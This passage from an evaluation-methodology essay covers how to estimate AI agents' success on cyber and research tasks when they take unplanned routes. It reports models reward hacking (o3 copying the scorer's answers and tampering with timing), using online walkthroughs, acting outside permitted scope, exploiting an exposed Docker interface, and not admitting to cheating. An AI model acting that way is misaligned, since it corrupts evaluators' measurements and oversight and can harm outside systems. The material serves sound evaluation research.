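AISI had meant the models to break into the outward-facing machines first, but the configuration error let them skip this step and reach protected internal systems directly. A milestone list would probably have started with that step, so the chained estimate would have missed any success that skipped it. Whether such a success should count depends on whether real networks have similar faults. In the next version, AISI plans to test starts outside and inside the network separately, which will show how much the extra access mattered.

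The success counts would be the same whether all 23 completed runs exploited the same weakness or each exploited a different one. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, while its median run took 15.4 hours. That difference could come from different routes or from more false starts on the same route.

The number of routes would matter for predicting how well the models would do if AISI repaired the network. If every run had used the same weakness, closing it might stop the models entirely, but closing one of ten equally good routes would barely change the success rate of an agent that keeps trying. If the models still succeeded after the first repair, that would prove they had another way in.

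### From frequent successes to rare ones

In the scientific tasks and "Zero Energy", agents used routes that the experts had not planned. These results don't provide a correction factor for a task with a success rate of 1 in 10,000, because the share of successes that follow the experts' list of milestones can change greatly with the agent's ability.

The table models an agent that first tries an expert's four-stage route, passing each stage with probability s. If it fails, it tries an unlisted route. In the first two rows, which compare a strong agent with a weak one, the unlisted route depends on one lucky discovery and works 2% of the time, regardless of the agent's ability. In the other two rows, the unlisted route has eight stages, and the agent also passes each of these with probability s.

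| Unlisted route | Stage pass rate s | Success by the listed route | Success by any route | Share of successes off the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lucky discovery | 0.9 | 65.6% | 66.3% | 1% |
| One lucky discovery | 0.1 | 0.01% | 2.01% | 99.5% |
| Eight further stages | 0.9 | 65.6% | 80.4% | 18% |
| Eight further stages | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

An evaluator who studied a hundred of the strong agent's successes would expect about one to come from the lucky discovery and might dismiss it, even though the same route makes the chained estimate for the weak agent 200 times too low. The strong agent uses the eight-stage route in nearly a fifth of its successes, but the weak agent almost never succeeds that way, so correcting the weak agent's estimate based on the strong agent's successes would be unnecessary.

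The 62% from *NatureBench* could therefore be too high or too low for a harder task. The steering experiment is weak evidence that the effect of route choice can be stable, since following the paper reduced the success rates of the stronger and the weaker model by nearly the same proportion, 27% and 28%. But both models succeeded on a large share of the tasks, so the comparison covers only a small part of the range of success rates.

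Success records also omit routes that agents nearly completed. In one NatureBench task, agents had to predict the products of chemical reactions. The paper's method, which used templates of local chemical changes, predicted the right product in 90.8% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead treated each reaction as text to translate, and had reached 58.5% when its time ran out. The run failed by a wide margin, but a strong baseline using the same general approach had reached 88.7%, which would have met the reproduction experiment's looser 5% criterion.

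Such cases may be fairly common. Among the roughly 610 unsuccessful runs, Wang and colleagues attributed 24.4%, or about 150, mainly to a lack of computing power or time. Some of these agents may have been on routes that would have worked with more of either. Another 45.1% failed mainly because the agent chose the wrong method, so agents that leave the expert's route also often choose a worse one.

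GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on "Zero Energy" leave the same uncertainty. The newer models completed the network, so it had at least one workable route, but Sol's zero successes don't show how close it came to finding one. According to Thesis9, AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. An evaluator could now compare Sol's failed runs with the successful ones to see whether it reached any of the same intermediate results. That comparison would not have been possible if AISI had tested only Sol.

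## Which shortcuts count as success

Counting every route to the goal can instead make the estimate too high, because some runs succeed only through a *test flaw*. This is a defect in the test environment that lets an agent score a success the real target would not allow. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether each success by an unplanned route is evidence of the danger.

Evaluators usually discuss this question under the term "cheating", which they define in different ways. Hamin and Edelman searched old test runs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Their *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. NIST's *Background* to the same work adds that this depends only on the evaluator's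 intent, not on what the model understood. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* instead counts any shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules.

For an inability argument, the developer needs to know whether the same actions would have reached the goal against the real target. Neither definition quite matches this question. A route that the test forbids should count if it would work in the world, because someone who misuses a model does not have to follow the test's rules. Routes that exist only in the test should not count, even if they are permitted.

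### Routes that the real target shares

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (September 2024) reports tests on more than a hundred hacking-competition challenges, in which the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. With 12 attempts at each, o1-preview solved 2.5% of the professional-level challenges and o1-mini 3.9%. OpenAI notes that most of the solutions were shortcuts the organisers had not foreseen. The designers of one challenge meant it to require an advanced Python technique, but a simple one they hadn't considered was enough.

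These solutions should count in any estimate of how often the models solve such challenges, because the weakness they exploited was in the target itself. Public solution guides for that challenge show only the advanced technique, so a milestone list taken from them would have left out the simple one.

CVE-Bench is a harder case. The agent has to exploit a publicly known vulnerability in a server's software, and it shows this by causing a specified effect, such as making the server stop responding. CAISI found that several models caused the effect without using the vulnerability. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to trap the server in an infinite loop but overloaded it with random data instead.

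The run counts as a failure if the developer claims that the model can't exploit this vulnerability. It counts as a success if the developer claims that the model can't take such a server offline, provided that the real server would be as easy to overload. A large company probably has protection against floods of traffic, but a small one may not.

According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the instructions now state that an agent fails if it disables the server by any means other than exploiting the known vulnerability. This rule is sensible for measuring skill with known vulnerabilities, but a developer who used the same scores to show that a model can't disable servers would be relying on an underestimate of that ability.

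### Flaws in the test

Some shortcuts work only on the test. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives several examples of models getting a high score without doing the task, which is commonly called *reward hacking*. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Its program instead found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the measurement of its running time. There would be no answer to copy outside the test, so this success should not count towards any claim about writing fast code.

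The o1 system card describes a less clear-cut case. OpenAI asked o1-preview to exploit a program running in a container, an isolated environment on a shared machine. A bug in OpenAI's infrastructure kept the container from starting. The model scanned the network and found that a misconfiguration had exposed the control interface of Docker, the software that runs the containers. It briefly tried to find out why the container had failed, then used Docker to start a new copy with a command that printed the flag.

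The program the model was meant to attack never ran, so the run is no evidence that the model could have exploited it. But real networks also have exposed control interfaces, so the run counts as a success if the claim is about finding and using such mistakes. The same reasoning applies to the unintended starting access in AISI's "Zero Energy" network.

### Answers in leaked or public material

Cybench is a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, and competitors have posted solutions to many of them online. In CAISI's records, GPT-5 solved challenges in three runs by finding the flag or a walkthrough on the internet, and o3 did so once. SWE-bench Verified, a set of past bugs in real software, has a similar weakness. In two runs, o3 looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the repair. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a flag without needing the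 internet, because someone had left it in a configuration file.

Successes that relied on a published walkthrough or a repaired version of the code should not count towards an estimate for new targets, because a company's network has no walkthrough and an unfixed bug has no repaired version to copy. But public information is also useful in real attacks. If the claim is that a model can't break into companies that are slow to install security updates, looking up a known vulnerability should count, because it is an ordinary part of such an attack. It should not count if the claim is that the model can't discover vulnerabilities.

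An evaluator has to decide which shortcuts count as success before the runs begin, because internet access changes which routes exist. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but in its cybersecurity tests it lets agents install software packages and visit a list of approved websites. It acknowledges that full access may be the most realistic way to measure what a model can do on some tasks. Blocking the internet keeps agents from looking up walkthroughs, but it can also block material that a real attacker would have.

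### Actions outside the test environment

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, with seven models. AISI identified 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of the runs (8%). This rate is a poor guide to other tests because the actions clustered in a few connected lines of activity on a single challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but AISI saw out-of-scope actions even when the agent had what it needed for the intended solution.

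A list of steps through a simulated network includes only routes inside that network. AISI observes that agents "explore routes their operators did not intend", and those routes can pass through systems outside the test. A person misusing a model would not be bound by the test's scope, so for a claim about misuse, any such route that would work should count toward the end-to-end success rate. For a claim about a model that the developer will run without outside access, such a route should count only if the agent could get around that restriction.

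Evaluators can't measure these routes by letting agents follow them, since that could harm people outside the test. They have to stop the run, and a stopped run is not evidence that the route would have failed. To learn how often a route works, they would need to build simulated versions of the outside systems.

### How often agents take shortcuts

Published cheating rates range from 0.1% to 37%, partly because evaluators count different things. Hamin and Edelman report successes through cheating as a share of all runs, and describe their figures as lower bounds. METR (2025) counted o3 runs in which it found reward hacking on HCAST and RE-Bench, two sets of software and AI-research tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives cheating as a share of apparent successes on tasks that take people more than eight hours. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, also uses the share of successes,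 for 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate from AISI's cybersecurity tests that includes failed attempts.

| Test | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 challenges | Successes from answers found online, among all runs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Successes from looking up newer code, among all runs | 0.1% |
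| SWE-bench Verified | Successes from disabling checks in the code, among all runs | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Successes without the named vulnerability, among all runs | 4.8% |
| HCAST | Runs by o3 with reward hacking | 0.7% |
| RE-Bench | Runs by o3 with reward hacking | about 30% |
| METR's tasks of over eight hours | Cheating among apparent successes | at least 16% |
| Cybench, 23 challenges | Cheating among successes | 37.1% |
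| AISI's cybersecurity tests | Runs by GPT-5.4 with an attempt to cheat | 14.1% |

In Kouremetis's Cybench tests without a warning against cheating, models passed 41.5% of all runs, 26.1% without cheating and 15.4% by cheating. The share passed by cheating is about 50 times the 0.3% of all runs that CAISI found on Cybench. Kouremetis concludes that earlier audits greatly underestimated the problem, but some of the gap must come from the choice of models. In CAISI's records, only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most capable models there, used online answers to solve challenges. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) also used only medium-difficulty challenges.

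Individual tasks can differ greatly from the averages. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward-hacked in every run that METR generated. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks. An evaluator can therefore remove many flawed successes by repairing a few tasks, but someone testing a single dangerous task can't assume that a low average applies to it.

Telling agents not to cheat helps only partly. Kouremetis's strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four models showed an increase. METR tried several such instructions with o3 on one task, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces the results. o3 reward-hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% when told to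 use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, the difference between 16 runs and 19 could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the instruction worked.

Evaluators need to read the record of what an agent did, not just ask it afterwards. In AISI's tests, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes any capability result, but this can still miss some cases. METR compared an automated monitor with a search for unusually high scores, and each missed reward hacking that the other found.

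### Flawed runs as missing data

Suppose that in 100 full runs, an agent succeeds three times by the expert's route, twice by an unplanned route that also exists in the real target, and once through a flaw in the test. A chained estimate that measured the expert's route perfectly would be 3%, but the relevant success rate in this sample is at least 5%.

The flawed run is missing data. Once the flaw had given the agent what it wanted, the agent had no reason to continue, so the evaluator doesn't know whether it would have succeeded without the flaw. If it would have failed, the observed rate is 5%, and if it would have succeeded, the rate is 6%. In general, with s relevant successes and f flawed ones in n runs,

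s/n ≤ observed rate ≤ (s + f)/n

Evaluators often choose a rule for counting the run that used a flaw instead of reporting this range. Marking it as a failure gives 5%, and marking it as a success gives 6%. Discarding it gives 5 out of 99, or 5.05%, which assumes the run would otherwise have been about as likely to succeed as the others. This assumption is doubtful if agents turn to flaws mainly when they are stuck, or if the agents that notice flaws are also the most likely to notice another route to a solution.

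The evaluator can narrow the range to a single number only by fixing the flaw and repeating the run. One repetition gives either 5% or 6%, depending partly on luck. If the evaluator saved the state from just before the agent used the flaw, continuing from there several times is better. If the agent succeeds in four of ten continuations, for example, the run counts as 0.4 of a success and the estimate is 5.4%.

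The number of runs is a larger source of uncertainty in this example. With 97.5% confidence, the upper limit on the success rate is 11.3% for five successes in 100 runs and 12.6% for six. For an inability argument, the evaluator should use 12.6% until the repeated run is finished.

Failures can be missing data as well. In the o1 case, the target did not start, so a failure would not have been evidence that the model lacked the skill. If 20 of the 94 failures in the example were caused by a broken target, only 80 runs would be informative. Discarding those 20 is reasonable if the breakdowns had nothing to do with the agent, and the observed rate is then between 5/80 and 6/80 (6.3% to 7.5%). A failure is also hard to interpret if the agent spent its whole budget trying unsuccessfully to exploit a test flaw. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful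 ones, so there may be many such runs.

The range can be far wider than one percentage point. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol to find its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people need, that a model completes half of the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
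|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

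METR normally counts such runs as failures, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. Of the three treatments, this one gives the lowest figure, less than a twentieth of the highest, so it is the least cautious one to use in an argument that a model can't do something.

### For and against strict exclusion

Excluding every flawed success keeps shortcuts from distorting the score. If a score includes answers copied from the scoring software, it may rise from one model to the next only because the newer model is better at finding the answers. It may then fall when someone repairs the test, even though the model has not changed. NIST adds that counting loophole solutions is unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions.

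The objection to exclusion is that it can discard evidence of resourcefulness that would matter in the world. An agent that finds an unexpected weakness in a test's infrastructure has shown a skill useful for attacking other systems. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes two researchers with different readings of the July 2026 incident and others like it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and emphasises the people who give agents the tools and access to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, stresses that agents from several developers repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when they looked useful. On either reading, an evaluator should expect an agent directed at a real target to try routes that are not on the list.

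Excluding successful runs can also bring back the single-path assumption. When CAISI developed its automated review, it found it useful to start with overzealous reviewers, for example ones that flagged every success that differed from the expected solution. People then checked the flagged runs. If an evaluator skipped that check and marked all flagged runs as failures, only the expert's route would count, and the estimate would again be too low. The check takes expertise. METR warns that it can be hard to tell a clever optimisation from a brittle trick, even when a computer scores the result.

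A flawed success can be useful evidence even if it isn't counted in the success rate. The o1 run doesn't show how often the model would break into a server without an exposed control interface, but it does show that the model will look around the network when its target doesn't respond. An evaluator who had assumed otherwise, and so set a very low limit δ on success by unlisted routes, would have to raise that limit.

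Whether to fix a weakness in a test server depends on the same comparison with the real target. CAISI recommends hardening test servers against unintended attacks, which is right if the real target would also resist those attacks. If the real target has the same weakness, the fix removes a route that belongs in the estimate, and the next round of testing will understate the model's capability.

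## Listing routes and bounding the ones not listed

After deciding which shortcuts count as success, an evaluator still has to include the task's remaining routes in the estimate. The evaluator can try to list them, or look for points that every route must cross and measure how often the agent gets past those points. Experts, search software and AI models have all produced useful lists of routes, but every list that anyone has been able to check was incomplete.

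### Lists from several experts

The obvious way to avoid relying on one reference solution is to ask more experts, who should work separately because people who share notes tend to look in the same places. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked ten security professionals to spend at least ten hours each looking for flaws in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 different flaws, but nobody found more than 13. Each found at least one critical flaw that gave high-level access to a system.

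Most participants found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws had only one or two finders each. The participants' valid findings add up to 69. If at least six people found each of the two common flaws, the other 47 flaws account for at most 57 findings, so at least 37 of them had a single finder. On average, each person found at least 3.7 flaws that nobody else did, and an eleventh person would probably have added about as many.

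A flaw is only one step of a route, and participants' lists would probably overlap more on a small test network than they did on 8,000 machines. The researchers also worked with the university to repair reported flaws, which may have removed some before other participants could find them. Even so, each expert listed about 14% of the known flaws on average, so a second and third expert are well worth paying for.

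Mathematics problems allow a more exact check. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected human solutions to 80 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and sorted them into 217 strategies. It defined a strategy by the decisive step in the argument, so rearranging the algebra did not count as a new strategy. The researchers asked four AI models to solve each problem in several distinct ways.

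| Subject | Strategies on the human list | Of these, found by the models | Valid new strategies from the models | Human list's share of all known strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 37 | 36 | 3 | 93% |
| Combinatorics | 43 | 32 | 20 | 68% |
| Geometry | 53 | 38 | 7 | 88% |
| Number theory | 45 | 37 | 4 | 92% |
| Probability | 39 | 32 | 16 | 71% |
| All | 217 | 175 | 50 | 81% |

The last column is an upper limit on how complete the human list was, since there may be strategies that neither people nor models found. Comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. The human list contains 175 of the models' 225 strategies, or 78%. If people and models found strategies independently, the human list would also contain about 78% of all strategies, which would put the total at about 279, or 12 more than the 267 known. The true total is probably higher, because obvious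 strategies are likely to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither.

Ecologists use this kind of comparison, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. An evaluator could apply it to two experts' lists of routes even if the agent has never succeeded. It would estimate how many routes both experts missed, but not how often the agent would succeed using them.

### Branching scenarios and automated search

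Some evaluators design tests with several routes. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, uses attack trees, which are diagrams of the different ways to reach a goal and what each step requires. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company derives the trees from real intrusions and then builds new networks to match them. A test can cover a single task, one branch of a tree, or a whole campaign with several possible paths.

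A tree built from past intrusions may omit methods that attackers haven't used or that investigators never discovered. Irregular also records "incorrect branching choices" as a type of failure. Anyone estimating a success rate would have to check that a choice marked incorrect was not a workable route missing from the tree.

The single-path assumption can also affect difficulty scores. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes splitting a scenario into ordered steps, scoring each one, and combining the scores so that the total is never below that of the hardest step. In an example based on a Russian espionage group's methods, the hardest of ten steps is moving from one computer to another. The total would overstate the scenario's difficulty for an agent that could get what it needed from the first computer.

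Evaluators who own the test network can also search it for routes using information an attacker wouldn't have. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to do this for Singapore Armed Forces training exercises. The system lists the software on every machine, checks which machines can connect to which, looks up published attacks and tries each one separately. It then searches for a chain of working attacks that leads to a chosen goal, carrying out each step on the real network.

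On a network of 46 machines, AEGIS found a route through several machines to the server that controlled the network's user accounts. It also discovered default passwords, open connections and firewall rules that the designers had not intended. Two other agents without inside knowledge made three runs each on this network, and neither moved from one machine to another in any run. An evaluator who saw only those six failures would not have known that a complete route existed.

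AEGIS missed routes too. Human experts wrote two attack scenarios for the same exercise, and one of them used no published software flaws, relying instead on the way Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, is designed to work. AEGIS mostly looks for published flaws, so it didn't produce routes of this kind. It also doesn't retry a failed attack from the same state, because each attempt takes 10 to 20 minutes, so a step that works one time in ten would usually drop out of the search after one attempt.

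AISI's "Zero Energy" network also tests how well experts can foresee routes. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) calls the network "threat-modelled", which means that its designers worked out how an attacker might get in so that they could prevent it. Both models still reached the goal, perhaps helped by the configuration error, which no list of routes based on the design would have included.

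These lists had different gaps, so an evaluator should combine several sources. Automated search is good at finding configuration mistakes, while human experts know how to misuse features that work as intended.

### Deciding when two runs follow the same route

Successful runs by other models or by people are another source of routes, but the evaluator needs a rule for telling one route from another. In the study by Yang and colleagues, two AI coders gave the same strategy label only 85% of the time, even for short mathematical solutions. Human coders who compared the original solutions agreed in 93% of cases.

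The number of routes counted can depend on the rule for telling them apart. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran 400 attacks on a server with three deliberately vulnerable services, 100 with each of four older models. Erdem counted each different sequence of attack phases as a separate strategy, and found that GPT-4o-mini used 98 strategies in its 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 4 used 28. Counting only the order in which an agent broke into the three services would give at most six routes among the runs that broke into all three.

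When checking a chained estimate, two runs should count as different routes if they passed different milestones, passed them in a different order, or got between them by means that could have different success rates. If the rule for separating routes is too fine, every run is a new route and the list never ends, while under too coarse a rule, a run that skipped a milestone may look like one that passed it.

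### Estimating the share of unseen routes

Suppose an evaluator sorts 40 successful runs and finds six routes. Three of the routes appear once, one appears twice, and the other two account for the remaining 35 runs. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next success uses a new route is the number of routes seen once, f₁, divided by the number of successes, n:

f₁ / n = 3 / 40 = 7.5%

This works because each of the 40 successful runs can be compared with the other 39. For three of them, the route appears in none of the others, so 3/40 estimates how often a success uses a route not found in 39 other successes. Comparing with 40 successes instead of 39 makes little difference. If the agent succeeds in a fifth of its runs, about 1.5% of all runs would be successes by a route not yet on the list.

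I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Researchers have recently applied it to AI. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses it to estimate how often a deployed system will meet conditions that its data barely covered. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how much knowledge a language model has that hasn't yet appeared in its outputs. Smoothing helps because the original estimate varies a lot from sample to sample.

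With 40 successes, this variation matters. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that in the worst case the average squared error is about 0.61/n for n successes. With 40 successes, the typical error would be 12 percentage points, larger than the 7.5% estimate itself. The error is often smaller, but the evaluator can't tell whether it is without knowing how common the unseen routes are. Even an estimate of zero doesn't rule out unseen routes, because a route that accounts for 2% of successes would be absent from a sample of 40 about 45% of the time.

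More data reduces the absolute error in the estimated share of successes that come from unseen routes, but the relative error may stay large. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can reliably keep the relative error small without assuming something about the distribution. An evaluator can therefore learn that unseen routes are rare among an agent's successes, but may be unable to tell whether they account for one success in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

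### Estimating the number of routes

The *Chao1* estimate, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced in 1984, gives a lower bound on the total number of routes. It also uses f₂, the number of routes seen exactly twice:

routes seen + f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 6 + 3² / (2 × 1) = 10.5

The bound follows from a short argument. If a route is expected to appear λ times in the sample, it is absent with probability of about e^(−λ), appears once with probability λe^(−λ), and appears twice with probability λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these probabilities over all routes gives the expected numbers of routes seen zero times, once and twice, written F₀, F₁ and F₂. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, then gives

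F₁² ≤ F₀ × 2F₂

so the expected number of unseen routes, F₀, is at least F₁²/(2F₂). The two sides are equal if all routes are equally common. If some are much rarer than others, the true number can be far above the bound. A thousand routes that each account for one success in a million would have almost no effect on what the evaluator sees in 40 runs.

The inequality holds for expected values, and the counts in one small sample can differ greatly from them. If the next success used one of the three routes seen once, f₁ and f₂ would both be 2, and the estimate would fall from 10.5 routes to 7.

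Chao1 estimates how many routes remain unseen in total, not how many the next few runs will reveal. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. Meanings that haven't yet appeared have a total probability of 21%, so five more answers would produce about one new meaning on average. Chao's estimate is higher because it covers every meaning that could ever appear. In the example with 40 successes, Chao1 estimates at least 4.5 unseen routes, but by the Good–Turing estimate the next five successes would reveal fewer than 0.4 new routes on average.

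### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers have a similar problem when they want to know what a long series of tests has missed. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds another program millions of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each path an input takes through the tested code as a species and applies the ecologists' estimates to the paths.

In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer called AFL tested an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, including 447 it had seen once and 70 it had seen twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

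Böhme's figures also show that the estimates can be wrong. They give a Chao1 estimate of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was supposed to be a lower bound, yet it was 18% higher than the one-week estimate. A likely reason is that AFL chooses new inputs based on what earlier ones found, while the formulas assume independent samples. Agents that carry notes from one run to the next would violate the same assumption.

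Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, planned two tests of such estimates. First, they would generate large programs with a known amount of reachable code. Second, they would group the inputs to real programs into longer or shorter periods, which shouldn't change a reliable estimate much. Evaluators could adapt the second test by grouping an agent's successes into batches of different sizes.

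Böhme also uses the method when a fuzzer has found no crashes. An input that exposed a flaw would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input exposes a flaw can't exceed the chance that it reveals a new species. Böhme calls this limit the *residual risk*.

An evaluator could use the Good–Turing estimate in an inability argument by sorting failed runs into kinds and treating a first success as a new kind. This is unlikely to give a better limit on success than the simpler one already available from n failed full runs, which is about 3.7/n. That limit is lower than the Good–Turing figure whenever four or more kinds of run have appeared exactly once. Sorting the failures may still show what the agent tends to try.

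### What to do without successes

The Good–Turing estimate of unseen routes requires successful runs, and a model that a developer believes to be incapable has few or none. The evaluator can get successes from an easier version of the task or from a more capable model, but the results then describe that version or model. *NOVA* (2026) states that, for AI systems that search for new knowledge, the Good–Turing estimate applies only to the system that produced the sample.

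Making a task easier can add or remove routes. An agent that starts with an administrator's password will probably use it, so its runs won't reveal ways to manage without one. Switching off a defence may open a route that the real target doesn't have. Hints can also produce successes. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) describes experts suggesting different approaches to an agent as it works, to learn how close it is to solving a task. The resulting successes show that a route exists, but the hints influence which route the agent takes. Giving the agent more time or tokens changes the task less and is probably the best option when it produces enough successes.

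A stronger AI model may not be a safe substitute for a weaker one, because a model with a higher success rate doesn't always use every route that the weaker one uses, even if it could. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) lends some support to the substitution, since it limits its claim about residual risk to attackers who have similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer of similar or lower efficiency.

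In Erdem's experiment, an evaluator who listed only the routes Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite took would have missed one that a weaker agent often tried. Gemini broke into all three services in 85 of 100 runs, while qwen2.5-coder, a small open model, did so in only 25. Yet in 57% of its runs the small model tried passwords found in one service on another, which Gemini never did. This difference may not come from the models themselves, because the small model's program kept the whole conversation, while Gemini saw only the most recent part.

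The mathematics results are similar. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems but found only 150 of the 217 human strategies, and the three other models found another 25 between them. Running the same models for two more rounds on a subset of 20 problems produced only two more strategies that were not on the human list, and the best model had still found only 39 of the 55 human strategies. When a model stops producing new routes, it may have run out of routes it can find while others remain.

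Substitutes are therefore more useful for finding routes than for estimating their probabilities. When a stronger model succeeds by an unlisted route, the evaluator can divide that route into stages and test the weaker model on each.

### Bounding success with cuts

An evaluator can bound P(S) without listing routes if the task has a known *cut*, a set of steps such that every route to the goal uses at least one of them. P(S) is then at most the sum of the probabilities that the agent completes each step in the cut.

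Suppose an agent outside a company's network can get in only through the mail server, the remote-access system or the public website, and gets through each in at most 5% of runs. It then gets into the network in at most 15% of runs, so its overall success rate can't be higher than 15%, however many routes there are inside.

A second cut lowers the limit. Suppose that, once inside, the agent can reach the company's database only by taking over one of two machines, and manages each with a probability of at most 4%. The two sums multiply:

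P(S) ≤ (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) × (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.012

With the same caps as stage rates, a chained estimate for one path would be 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. The layered limit is six times higher because a step from the first cut can combine with a step from the second in six ways.

The multiplication is valid only if every route crosses the first cut before the second, and if the caps on the second hold after every possible history. A hidden condition can make both layers easy at once, as in the example of companies that used one weak password everywhere. Suppose the agent gets through both layers at 8% of companies and through only the first at another 7%. Separate trials at randomly chosen companies would give pass rates of 15% and 8%, which multiply to a supposed limit of 1.2%. The agent's actual success rate is 8%, over six times that limit.

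The evaluator can't test every history, but can start the second layer's trials from a favourable one by giving the agent all the passwords, network maps and access it might plausibly have gained on the way in. If the cap holds from there, it probably holds from less favourable states too, unless the extra material distracts the agent from something it does better. Each trial also needs to give the agent as much time as it could have left in a full run.

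The amount of testing required depends heavily on how the evaluator measures the caps. The table gives the number of trials, all failures, that would support the limit of 0.012 with 97.5% overall confidence. It assumes each layer takes half as long as a full run.

| What the evaluator tests | Failed trials needed | Equivalent number of full runs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole task | 306 | 306 |
| Each of the five steps separately | 572 | 286 |
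| Each layer as a whole, by any means | 80 | 40 |

Testing the steps separately saves almost no work, because each of the five caps needs its own evidence. Placing the agent before a layer and counting it as a pass if the agent gets through by any means takes far less work. The evaluator then doesn't need to list the steps in the cut and can't leave one out by mistake. This is still a milestone estimate, but each milestone is a boundary that every route has to cross.

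The evaluator still has to check that every route to the goal crosses the boundary. In "Zero Energy", the configuration error let models bypass the outward-facing machines. Automated scanning can catch such mistakes. AEGIS maps the network as it actually is by testing the connections from every machine to every other. The evaluator can then remove the supposed cut from this map and check whether any path to the goal is left. This works even if nobody knows all the attacks that might succeed at the boundary.

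The map leaves out some routes, though. A wholly different strategy, such as finding a copy in cloud storage, crosses neither layer, so its probability of success has to be added after the multiplication, like the term δ for unlisted routes. If the limit on that probability is 0.01, the total is 0.022, and routes that bypass both layers account for nearly half of it.

### Forcing the path

A task designer can also make the single-path assumption true by having each stage require a secret that only the previous stage produces. For example, completing the first stage could reveal a long random key that decrypts the files for the second. An agent without the key can't begin the second stage, so every successful run passes all the milestones in order.

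This would have helped show whether agents in the "scavenger hunt" of Højmark and colleagues skipped puzzles or only forgot to submit answers. If each puzzle's solution had been the key to the next file, agents could not have skipped puzzles, and any remaining gap between the two gradings would have come from the submissions.

The designer has to create new keys for each run and keep them out of configuration files and the scoring software, where agents have found answers before. The agent can still solve each stage in its own way, since scoring depends only on the key. With these precautions, P(C) equals P(S) for the test, apart from a negligible chance of guessing a key.

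The starting states can still be unrealistic, because an agent given the key to the third stage lacks what it would have learned about the network during the first two. But the single-path assumption holds by construction in forced tasks, so any clear difference between the chained estimate and the success rate in full runs must come from the starting states or another cause unrelated to alternative routes. This makes forced tasks a good way to test the rest of the milestone method.

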